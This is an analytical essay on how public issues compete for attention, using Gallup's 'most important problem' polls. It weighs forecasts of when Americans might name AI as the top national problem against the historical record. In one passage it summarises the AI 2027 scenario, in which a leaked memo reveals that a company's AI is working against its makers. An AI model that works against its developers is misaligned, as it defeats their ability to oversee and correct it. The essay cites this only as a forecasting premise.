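P is the share of people concerned about an issue, and Q is the share concerned about competing issues. M is news coverage of the issue, and N is coverage of the competing issues. The first term is recruitment, in which coverage of the issue draws people away from other concerns. The second is defection, in which coverage of other issues draws people away from this one. The numbers b and c give the strength of each flow.

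Under the formula, an issue's share of concern stops rising when the flows are equal, so that b·M·Q = c·N·P. If b and c are about the same, this ceiling equals the issue's share of the coverage, M/(M + N). An issue with a third of the news would then settle at about a third of the answers, and only an issue that took up nearly all the news could approach 100%.

Zhu tested the theory on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. He counted stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening newscasts of three networks, and compared the counts with polls on the most important problem. News about the deficit and news about the war each drew public concern away from the other issue, with similar strength. But both kinds of news increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often speculated about the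 damage to the economy.

Zhu concluded that four of the six relationships fitted the theory, but only two of those four were statistically significant. He had only 16 polls and drew straight lines between them to get 48 weekly values, so at least two-thirds of the weeks had no poll of their own. This method tends to make results look more certain than they are. CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022) reports that a later study by Zhu and Winson Peng covered about 60 years of American opinion and found that competition prevailed over cooperation and coexistence. Zhu directs CCR, a research center, so this is not an independent check.

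Gallup's figures show more clearly that problems compete for public attention. Between September and October 2001, mentions of terrorism, war and national security rose by about 63 points, while mentions of all other problems together fell by about 80. In 2020, UPI reported, the share naming the government and poor leadership fell from 32% in February to 20% in April as mentions of COVID-19 rose.

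*Capacity, Diversity, and Volatility of the Public Agenda* (McCombs and Zhu, 1995) examined Gallup answers from 1954 to 1994. Capacity is the number of issues on the agenda at once, diversity is how evenly people spread their attention across them, and volatility is how quickly issues come and go. McCombs and Zhu found no significant rise in capacity but strong evidence that diversity and volatility had both increased. They attributed this to education making people aware of more issues while the room for those issues stayed the same.

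Edy and Meirick (2019), in *A Nation Fragmented*, argue that between 1975 and 2014 Americans came to agree less about the country's most important problems than they had when broadcast news dominated. British and German polls suggest a similar trend. Camargo and colleagues measured the "effective number of issues", the number of equally popular issues that would split attention as much as the real ones do. Four issues with 25% of attention each give 4, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give about 2.6. In Britain the number rose from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015. In Germany it rose from 9 in 2010 to about 12 in 2014, then fell steeply the next year when migration came to dominate, so fragmentation can evidently reverse within a year.

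The American agenda is now fragmented. In Gallup's September 2026 table, the government and poor leadership led with 30%. The percentages for all problems added up to at least 133%, so the leading problem had at most about 23% of all mentions, compared with 43% for terrorism in October 2001. Economic problems together drew 25% to 38% in the first nine months of 2026. A new risk could have ranked first that September with 31%, which would not have been enough in October 2001. But it would have had to draw respondents from nearly fifty categories, and many of those respondents are loyal to a complaint about one party or the other.

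There is little sign that fragmentation has limited how high concern can rise after a major shock. COVID-19 reached 45% in a fragmented country, almost the same as terrorism nineteen years earlier, and the economy reached 86% in between. Crowding probably does more to limit slow-growing concerns, because they never get a month in which everything else drops out of the news.

### Whether attention now moves faster

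In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues argue that the public now takes up and drops topics faster than it used to. Using 43 billion tweets, they found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's fifty most used for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtag use came to rise and fall more steeply, but the average height of the peaks hardly changed. They found similar trends in Google searches, Reddit comments, four decades of cinema ticket sales and a century of phrases in books.

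Their explanation is also a model of competition. A topic grows because people imitate one another, and slows as they get bored with it and turn to other topics. When the researchers raised only the rates at which people produce and consume content, simulated topics rose and fell faster but reached the same height. The model fits their data closely, but it may not apply to everything people attend to, because visits to Wikipedia pages and citations of scientific papers showed almost no such acceleration.

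The polling cases are weak evidence that public concern now rises and fades faster than it used to. Concern about Cuba in 1962 took at least four months to halve, while concern about the oil spill and Ebola halved in about one. But pollsters seldom asked the open question every month before 2001, so the older polls could not have shown such a quick fall. The oil spill and Ebola were also small peaks, which halve when only a few people stop naming the issue. Concern about Cuba rose 22 points between August and late September 1962, faster than concern about the war with Iran rose in 2026.

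Studies using longer data series disagree. McCombs and Zhu found that issues came and went faster by the 1990s, but Camargo and colleagues report that Edy and Meirick, who updated that work, found little change in volatility. Part of the disagreement may arise because McCombs and Zhu used a method that doctors use to estimate how long patients survive, and issues can return after they fade.

Camargo and colleagues used a measure of surprise that compares each distribution of answers with the one before it. A simpler index, which adds up all the changes and halves the total, gives 20 points both when one issue loses 20 and two others gain 10 each, and when twenty issues each move by 2. The surprise measure responds much more to the first case. It had no clear trend in British polls from 1985 to 2016 or German polls from 2011 to 2018, though in Britain it jumped when MORI added new categories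 and after the attacks of September 2001.

People can talk about a topic on Twitter for a day without ever thinking of it as a problem for the country, and a monthly poll would miss most of what happened there between polls. The public may well move through topics faster than it used to, but the polls give little reason to shorten the times in the table. The slowest known fall, in which economic concern took 65 months to halve, began in 2009, when Twitter already had millions of users.

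## Forecasts for AI and what the record implies

Several groups of forecasters have predicted how many Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem. Nearly every group's forecast for 2025 was too high. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 are much bolder, and they can be judged against how quickly and how often past technology risks became public priorities.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast eleven measures of AI for the end of 2025, including the share of Americans whom Gallup would count under "Advancement of computers/technology". Epoch AI, a research group that analyzed the 421 entries, reported a median forecast of 2% and an outcome of 0.625%. The share had been about 0.38% in the last four polls of 2024, so the typical forecaster expected it to grow about fivefold in a year, but it grew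 by about two-thirds.

The outcome is approximate because Gallup printed only asterisks for this category in October and November 2025. According to Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, the survey's rule was to average Gallup's latest four polls, so the scorers had to choose numbers to replace the asterisks. But no sensible choice would have brought the average above 1%, so the 2% forecast was too high.

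The same people made the opposite mistake about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized $16 billion by the end of the year, when the figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI found that many had projected growth of two or three times a year from a starting figure that was months out of date. Correcting the starting figure would have raised their forecast to about $19 billion at most, so most of the error came from growth being faster than they expected. They did well at forecasting scores on tests of AI's abilities. For example, they forecast a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model got 40.7%.

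AI became as capable as the forecasters expected and earned almost twice as much, yet public attention grew far less than they expected. They therefore misjudged the public's reaction rather than how fast AI would improve.

Epoch AI's reading of the written explanations suggests why. Some of the people who forecast more than 5% expected attention to jump because of lost jobs and worry about AI safety. Most others probably picked a round number such as 1% or 2% because they expected attention to rise a little. AI Digest had also recruited forecasters mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would have "extremely bad" results, such as human extinction. People who think about a risk every day may overestimate how often others think about it.

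Smaller groups came closer. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, put the figure at 1.15%, and ten members of a Harvard student group on AI safety put it at 1.24% in a separate Metaculus question. Bettors on Manifold centered on about 1% but gave an 18% chance to a result above 5%. The gap between 1.15% and 0.625% is barely larger than the sampling error of four pooled polls, so these forecasts were reasonable. Staff of the AI Futures Project, best known for a scenario of very fast AI progress, also did particularly well on this question compared with other entrants, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

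In one case, bettors guessed too low: late in 2025, they gave a 22% chance on Manifold that Gallup would report 1% for the category before the year ended, and Gallup's December poll reported that figure. A few respondents can decide a bet like that, so the result is weak evidence about anyone's judgment.

### Forecasts for 2026 to 2028

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the 2025 survey, forecast at the start of 2026 that the technology category would be at 2% that December. Cotra gave a 20% chance that it would be below 1% and a 20% chance that it would be above 7%. Every reading from January to October 2026 was 1% or lower.

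Metaculus has asked since June 2025 what share of Americans will name AI or technology in January 2028. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives its forecasts as ranks. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a poll figure for October 2027.

| Forecaster | When | Subject | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Start of 2026 | Gallup's technology category, December 2026 | 2% (range 1% to 7%) |
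| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Share naming AI, October 2027 | 20% |
| Metaculus, 136 forecasters | August 2025 | Share naming AI or technology, January 2028 | 19.3% |
| Metaculus, 96 forecasters | July 2026 | The same | 11.7% |
| Ren and Khoja | December 2025 | AI or automation among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election | 45% chance |
| Ren and Khoja | December 2025 | AI at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028 | 85% chance |
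| Manifold | May 2026 | AI ranks at least as high as abortion on Gallup's question in 2028 | 60% chance |

The Metaculus estimate fell by 7.6 points in eleven months. Forecasters argued for a low figure partly because all technology answers together had stayed under 0.5% for three years, and because even leading issues score low (immigration 14%, inflation 9%, democracy 5%). Some of the fall may come from a change in who was forecasting, since fewer people contributed to the second estimate.

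The two forecasts that compare AI with abortion are less bold than they sound. In October 2026 abortion and technology each had 1% in Gallup's table, so AI could match abortion without more people naming it. Ren and Khoja may have been more confident because they had a broader idea of a "political issue" in mind. Their top-five forecast would require a much larger rise. In April 2026 a reading of 9% would have made AI third among the non-economic problems in Gallup's table, behind government and immigration, and probably about fifth overall.

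In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that a company's most advanced AI is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority. By then AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. A rise from 1% to 20% within a month would be 3.2 in log-odds, about as fast as public concern rose over the Gulf oil spill in 2010.

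That is fast but has precedents. The height is harder to believe, given the kind of event involved. The Cambridge Analytica story also came from a whistleblower and newspapers and led to hearings in Congress, but Gallup's technology category stayed below 0.5% afterwards. The memo in the scenario describes a much more frightening danger, to a public that already dislikes the company. Still, among the new dangers in the record, only Cuba passed 20% without either deaths or disruption at home, and the president was then on television warning of nuclear war.

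### An estimate without a trigger event

The simplest forecast extends the trend in AI's own past readings. AI's share rose from 0.38% in late 2024 to 1% in August to October 2026, which moved its log-odds from ln(0.0038/0.9962), or −5.57, to −4.60. That is a rise of 0.97 over 22 months, or 0.044 a month, which doubles the share about every sixteen months. The log-odds of 10% are −2.20, which requires a further rise of 2.40. At 0.044 a month that takes 54 months from September 2026, so the technology category would reach 10% in about March 2031.

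On the way there, it would be at 1.1% in December 2026, 2.0% in January 2028 and 3.2% at the end of 2028. Reaching the Metaculus estimate of 11.7% for January 2028 would require growth more than three times as fast.

The readings are the weak part of the calculation. A printed 1% can be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and the starting figure depends on what the scorers substitute for asterisks. The table shows how the result changes when either one does. The 0.45% is Epoch AI's average for March to December 2024.

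| Starting share | Share in August to October 2026 | Rise in log-odds per month | Time from September 2026 to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, late 2024 | 1% | 0.044 | 4.5 years |
| 0.45%, March to December 2024 | 1% | 0.032 | 6 years |
| 0.38%, late 2024 | 0.5% | 0.013 | 21 years |
| 0.38%, late 2024 | 1.5% | 0.063 | 2.6 years |

There may be no trend to extend, because the July 2026 figure of 0.25% is below the figure for late 2024. Steady growth over several years is also rare in the record. Concern about drugs grew at 0.08 a month from 1985 to 1989, but much of that growth came in the last few months of the period. Concern about AIDS took almost ten years to reach 3%, and concern about the environment has hardly changed since 2002.

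### Adding a trigger event

How fast an issue rises after a trigger event hardly matters to a forecast, because the rise is short compared with the wait for the event. An issue starting at 1% would pass 10% in less than two weeks if it rose as fast as terrorism in 2001, in about 25 days at the speed of COVID-19 or the oil spill, in about 40 days at the speed of the war with Iran, and in about ten weeks at the speed of Cuba in 1962. The forecast therefore depends on the yearly chance of a trigger event (*q*) and the chance that such an event lifts AI above 10% (*r*).

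A trigger event here is something involving AI that leads the national news for at least a week. The record gives some idea of *r*. Five of the technology risks had a comparable event and at least one reading after it: nuclear war (the Cuban crisis), the Gulf oil spill, BSE, genetically modified food and online privacy (Cambridge Analytica). The first two passed 10%, so *r* is 40%. Without nuclear war, which involved a standoff between two armed governments, it is 25%. For terrorism, COVID-19 and AIDS, the three dangers that killed more than 1,000 people in the United States, it is 67%.

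With so few cases, these rates are very rough. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to about 80%. Counting the break-in at Hugging Face as a trigger event for AI would add a failure and lower the 40% rate to 33%.

Two comparisons help to bound *q*, which nobody can measure. Since 1970, American unemployment has risen by at least two percentage points about once every seven or eight years, a yearly chance of about 13%. Online privacy had three major scandals between 2013 and 2018 (the Snowden leaks, Equifax and Cambridge Analytica), or about 50% a year. If each year is independent and has at most one such event, the chance that AI passes 10% at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *qr*)^*T*. With *q* = 25%, *r* = 40% and *T* = 2, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The table gives the chance by the end of 2028.

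| Yearly chance of a trigger event | Technology risks without nuclear war (25%) | Technology risks (40%) | Risks with mass deaths (67%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 13% |
| 25% | 12% | 19% | 31% |
| 50% | 23% | 36% | 56% |

The answers range from 5% to 56%, so anyone quoting one should give its row and column. The extreme at the bottom right is the least plausible, because frequent events tend to be small. Privacy scandals came every couple of years and never changed the reading, while attacks like those of September 2001 are very rare. Someone without a strong view could start in the middle of the table, at about 20%.

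The middle figure rises to 41% over five years. The slow trend could also matter by then, since it would reach 10% in early 2031 if it holds. Giving it a one-in-five chance of holding raises the five-year figure to 53%.

These figures are for passing 10% at any time, but the Metaculus question is about a single month. If its 11.7% is a median, as Metaculus's estimates for numerical questions usually are, the forecasters think a reading above that in January 2028 is as likely as not. If AI follows the earlier technology risks, it would have only a 40% chance of passing 10% even if a trigger event in 2027 were certain, and the reading would also have to stay above 10% until January. The oil spill fell below 10% within a month of its peak. If AI follows the mass-death class, where terrorism stayed above 10% for a year and a half, the yearly chance of a trigger event would have to be about 70%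 to match the forecast. The estimate makes sense only to someone who expects AI to behave differently from earlier risks.

### Lost jobs

People who expect this most often cite jobs. Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, made a specific version of the argument in a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* Hall thinks Americans outside the technology industry do not care much about AI yet, and cites its rank of 29th on Blue Rose Research's list. Hall predicts a "real populist backlash" when unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people see AI as the cause.

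Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and 5% expect more. Among AI experts, 39% expect fewer and 19% expect more. But these forecasts cover the next twenty years, while Gallup asks about problems facing the country today. The people who in 2000 expected the environment to be the top problem in 25 years were also predicting a distant harm.

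Layoffs would remove that obstacle by making the harm immediate. But they might not raise the technology category much, because Gallup would count many of the answers under jobs or the economy. Hall's prediction could therefore come true, with angry voters and new laws, while the forecasts in the first table fail.

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, expects mistakes in the other direction as well. Leicht thinks that within a few years much of the electorate will see that AI matters, but that its prominence will depend on "broader societal moods" rather than on what AI is doing. Leicht also expects people to blame AI for unemployment from any source once job losses become a political subject, so an ordinary recession could make AI a leading issue, while a real wave of automation during a boom could leave it with little public attention.

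Leicht's argument fits the record in one respect. In 2010 people named the oil spill itself, because television showed it every night. In 2008 they named the economy, because the causes of its decline were hard to see. Whether people name AI in the next recession will depend on how often politicians and journalists name it first. The 13% yearly chance of a large rise in unemployment is therefore a fair starting point for estimating the chance of this kind of trigger event, but it has to be lowered because people may not blame AI.

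### Daily use

Unlike most earlier technological dangers, AI is something people deal with themselves. Verasight's poll report *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) found that 60% of Americans had used an AI chatbot in the past month, twice as many as had read a newspaper, and that 56% felt at least some anxiety about AI's rise. Familiarity has not made people like it more. According to Gallup, the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

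Widespread use could help make AI a public priority because people would notice a change for the worse without hearing about it in the news, as drivers did in the oil embargo. But the embargo became a priority because it left drivers short of fuel, whereas chatbots mostly give people something they didn't have before, and a person who dislikes them can usually stop using them.

Social media is the closest precedent for AI. Hall points out that Americans have viewed it negatively for ten years, with protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, but without meaningful political action. That describes Congress well, though Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts. Most Americans use social media daily and many dislike it, yet Gallup's technology category has not risen above 1% in any published poll.

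### Repeated incidents

In Kingdon's account, officials seldom act after a single disaster but do act after a series of similar events. AI seems likely to cause such a series, and each break-in, scandal or lawsuit might prepare the public to react more strongly to the next one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for this. It reports that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's government summit on AI at Bletchley Park, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides that families linked to chatbots. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children did most to make people want to act, and the risk of human extinction did least in every demographic group.

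They attribute the weakness of extinction warnings to three habits of mind: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and better remember information they can relate to their own lives. The third fits the polls best, since people readily name cancer and war, which also remind them of death. About 60% of the public has said in various polls that it is concerned about losing control of AI, so the warnings, much like those about nuclear war, have produced concern but not salience.

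The searches were not matched by answers to Gallup's question either. The technology category was under 0.5% in October and November 2025, one and two months after the suicide stories. A search takes a few seconds and can come from a small, alarmed minority, so it is much easier to prompt than an answer that puts AI ahead of inflation. Trippenbach and Scala of the Seismic Foundation and their two co-authors from other organizations all want to mobilize the public on AI, and they may be too hopeful about what communication can do. They cite *The Day After* as a film that changed opinion on nuclear weapons, but the viewer studies Fiske reviewed found no measurable change in views on policy.

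Leicht doubts that a series of incidents will steadily build public concern. In Leicht's view, the most serious risks, including misuse of AI in hacking and biology and systems that act unpredictably, do not have "a neat ramp to salience", because things may go well until they suddenly do not, and warnings may be hard to interpret. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since specialists thought it important but most people had no way to tell what it meant for them.

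### Campaign money

Rob Toews, a columnist for *Forbes*, predicted that AI would be one of the central issues of the 2026 midterm elections. Bettors on Manifold gave the prediction a 63% chance in March and a 49% chance by May. Toews will judge the outcome, so the market may settle either way. In October, at the height of the campaign, 1% of respondents named technology in answer to Gallup's question.

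Political spending does not always raise an issue's profile. Trippenbach and colleagues note that several of the new political committees were set up to elect legislators inclined not to regulate AI, and such committees have little reason to make voters think about it. Leicht argues that donors on both sides could keep parts of AI policy out of the debate for some time, because it is not hard to persuade a politician to talk about the second-biggest issue instead. Leicht has a stake in this claim, since the essay urges people in AI policy to settle technical questions before those questions become popular causes.

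The incentives could reverse in the 2028 presidential race. Blue Rose Research's tests suggest that populist messages about AI win votes for Democrats, and a candidate who believes that will use them every day for a year. The drug scare of 1989 shows that a president can greatly increase a worry people already have. Ordinary advertising has less effect. If only one party takes up AI, its rise as a public priority will probably be limited to that party's voters, as the later rises of terrorism and COVID-19 were.

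### Competing problems

AI would also have to displace problems that people already feel strongly about. In December 2025, AP-NORC asked Americans to name, in their own words, up to five issues that the government should work on in the coming year. About seven in ten mentioned the economy, 44% immigration and 41% healthcare. In Gallup's poll that month, where people usually give one answer, 4% named healthcare.

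The difference shows how few mentions an issue gets on Gallup's question when it is not people's first choice. In the AP-NORC poll, 22% of Democrats named the environment, which has stayed at 1% or 2% on Gallup's question for most of this century. AI could become an issue that many voters consistently want their government to address, as the environment is for Democrats, and still be at 1% or 2% in Gallup's table in 2028.
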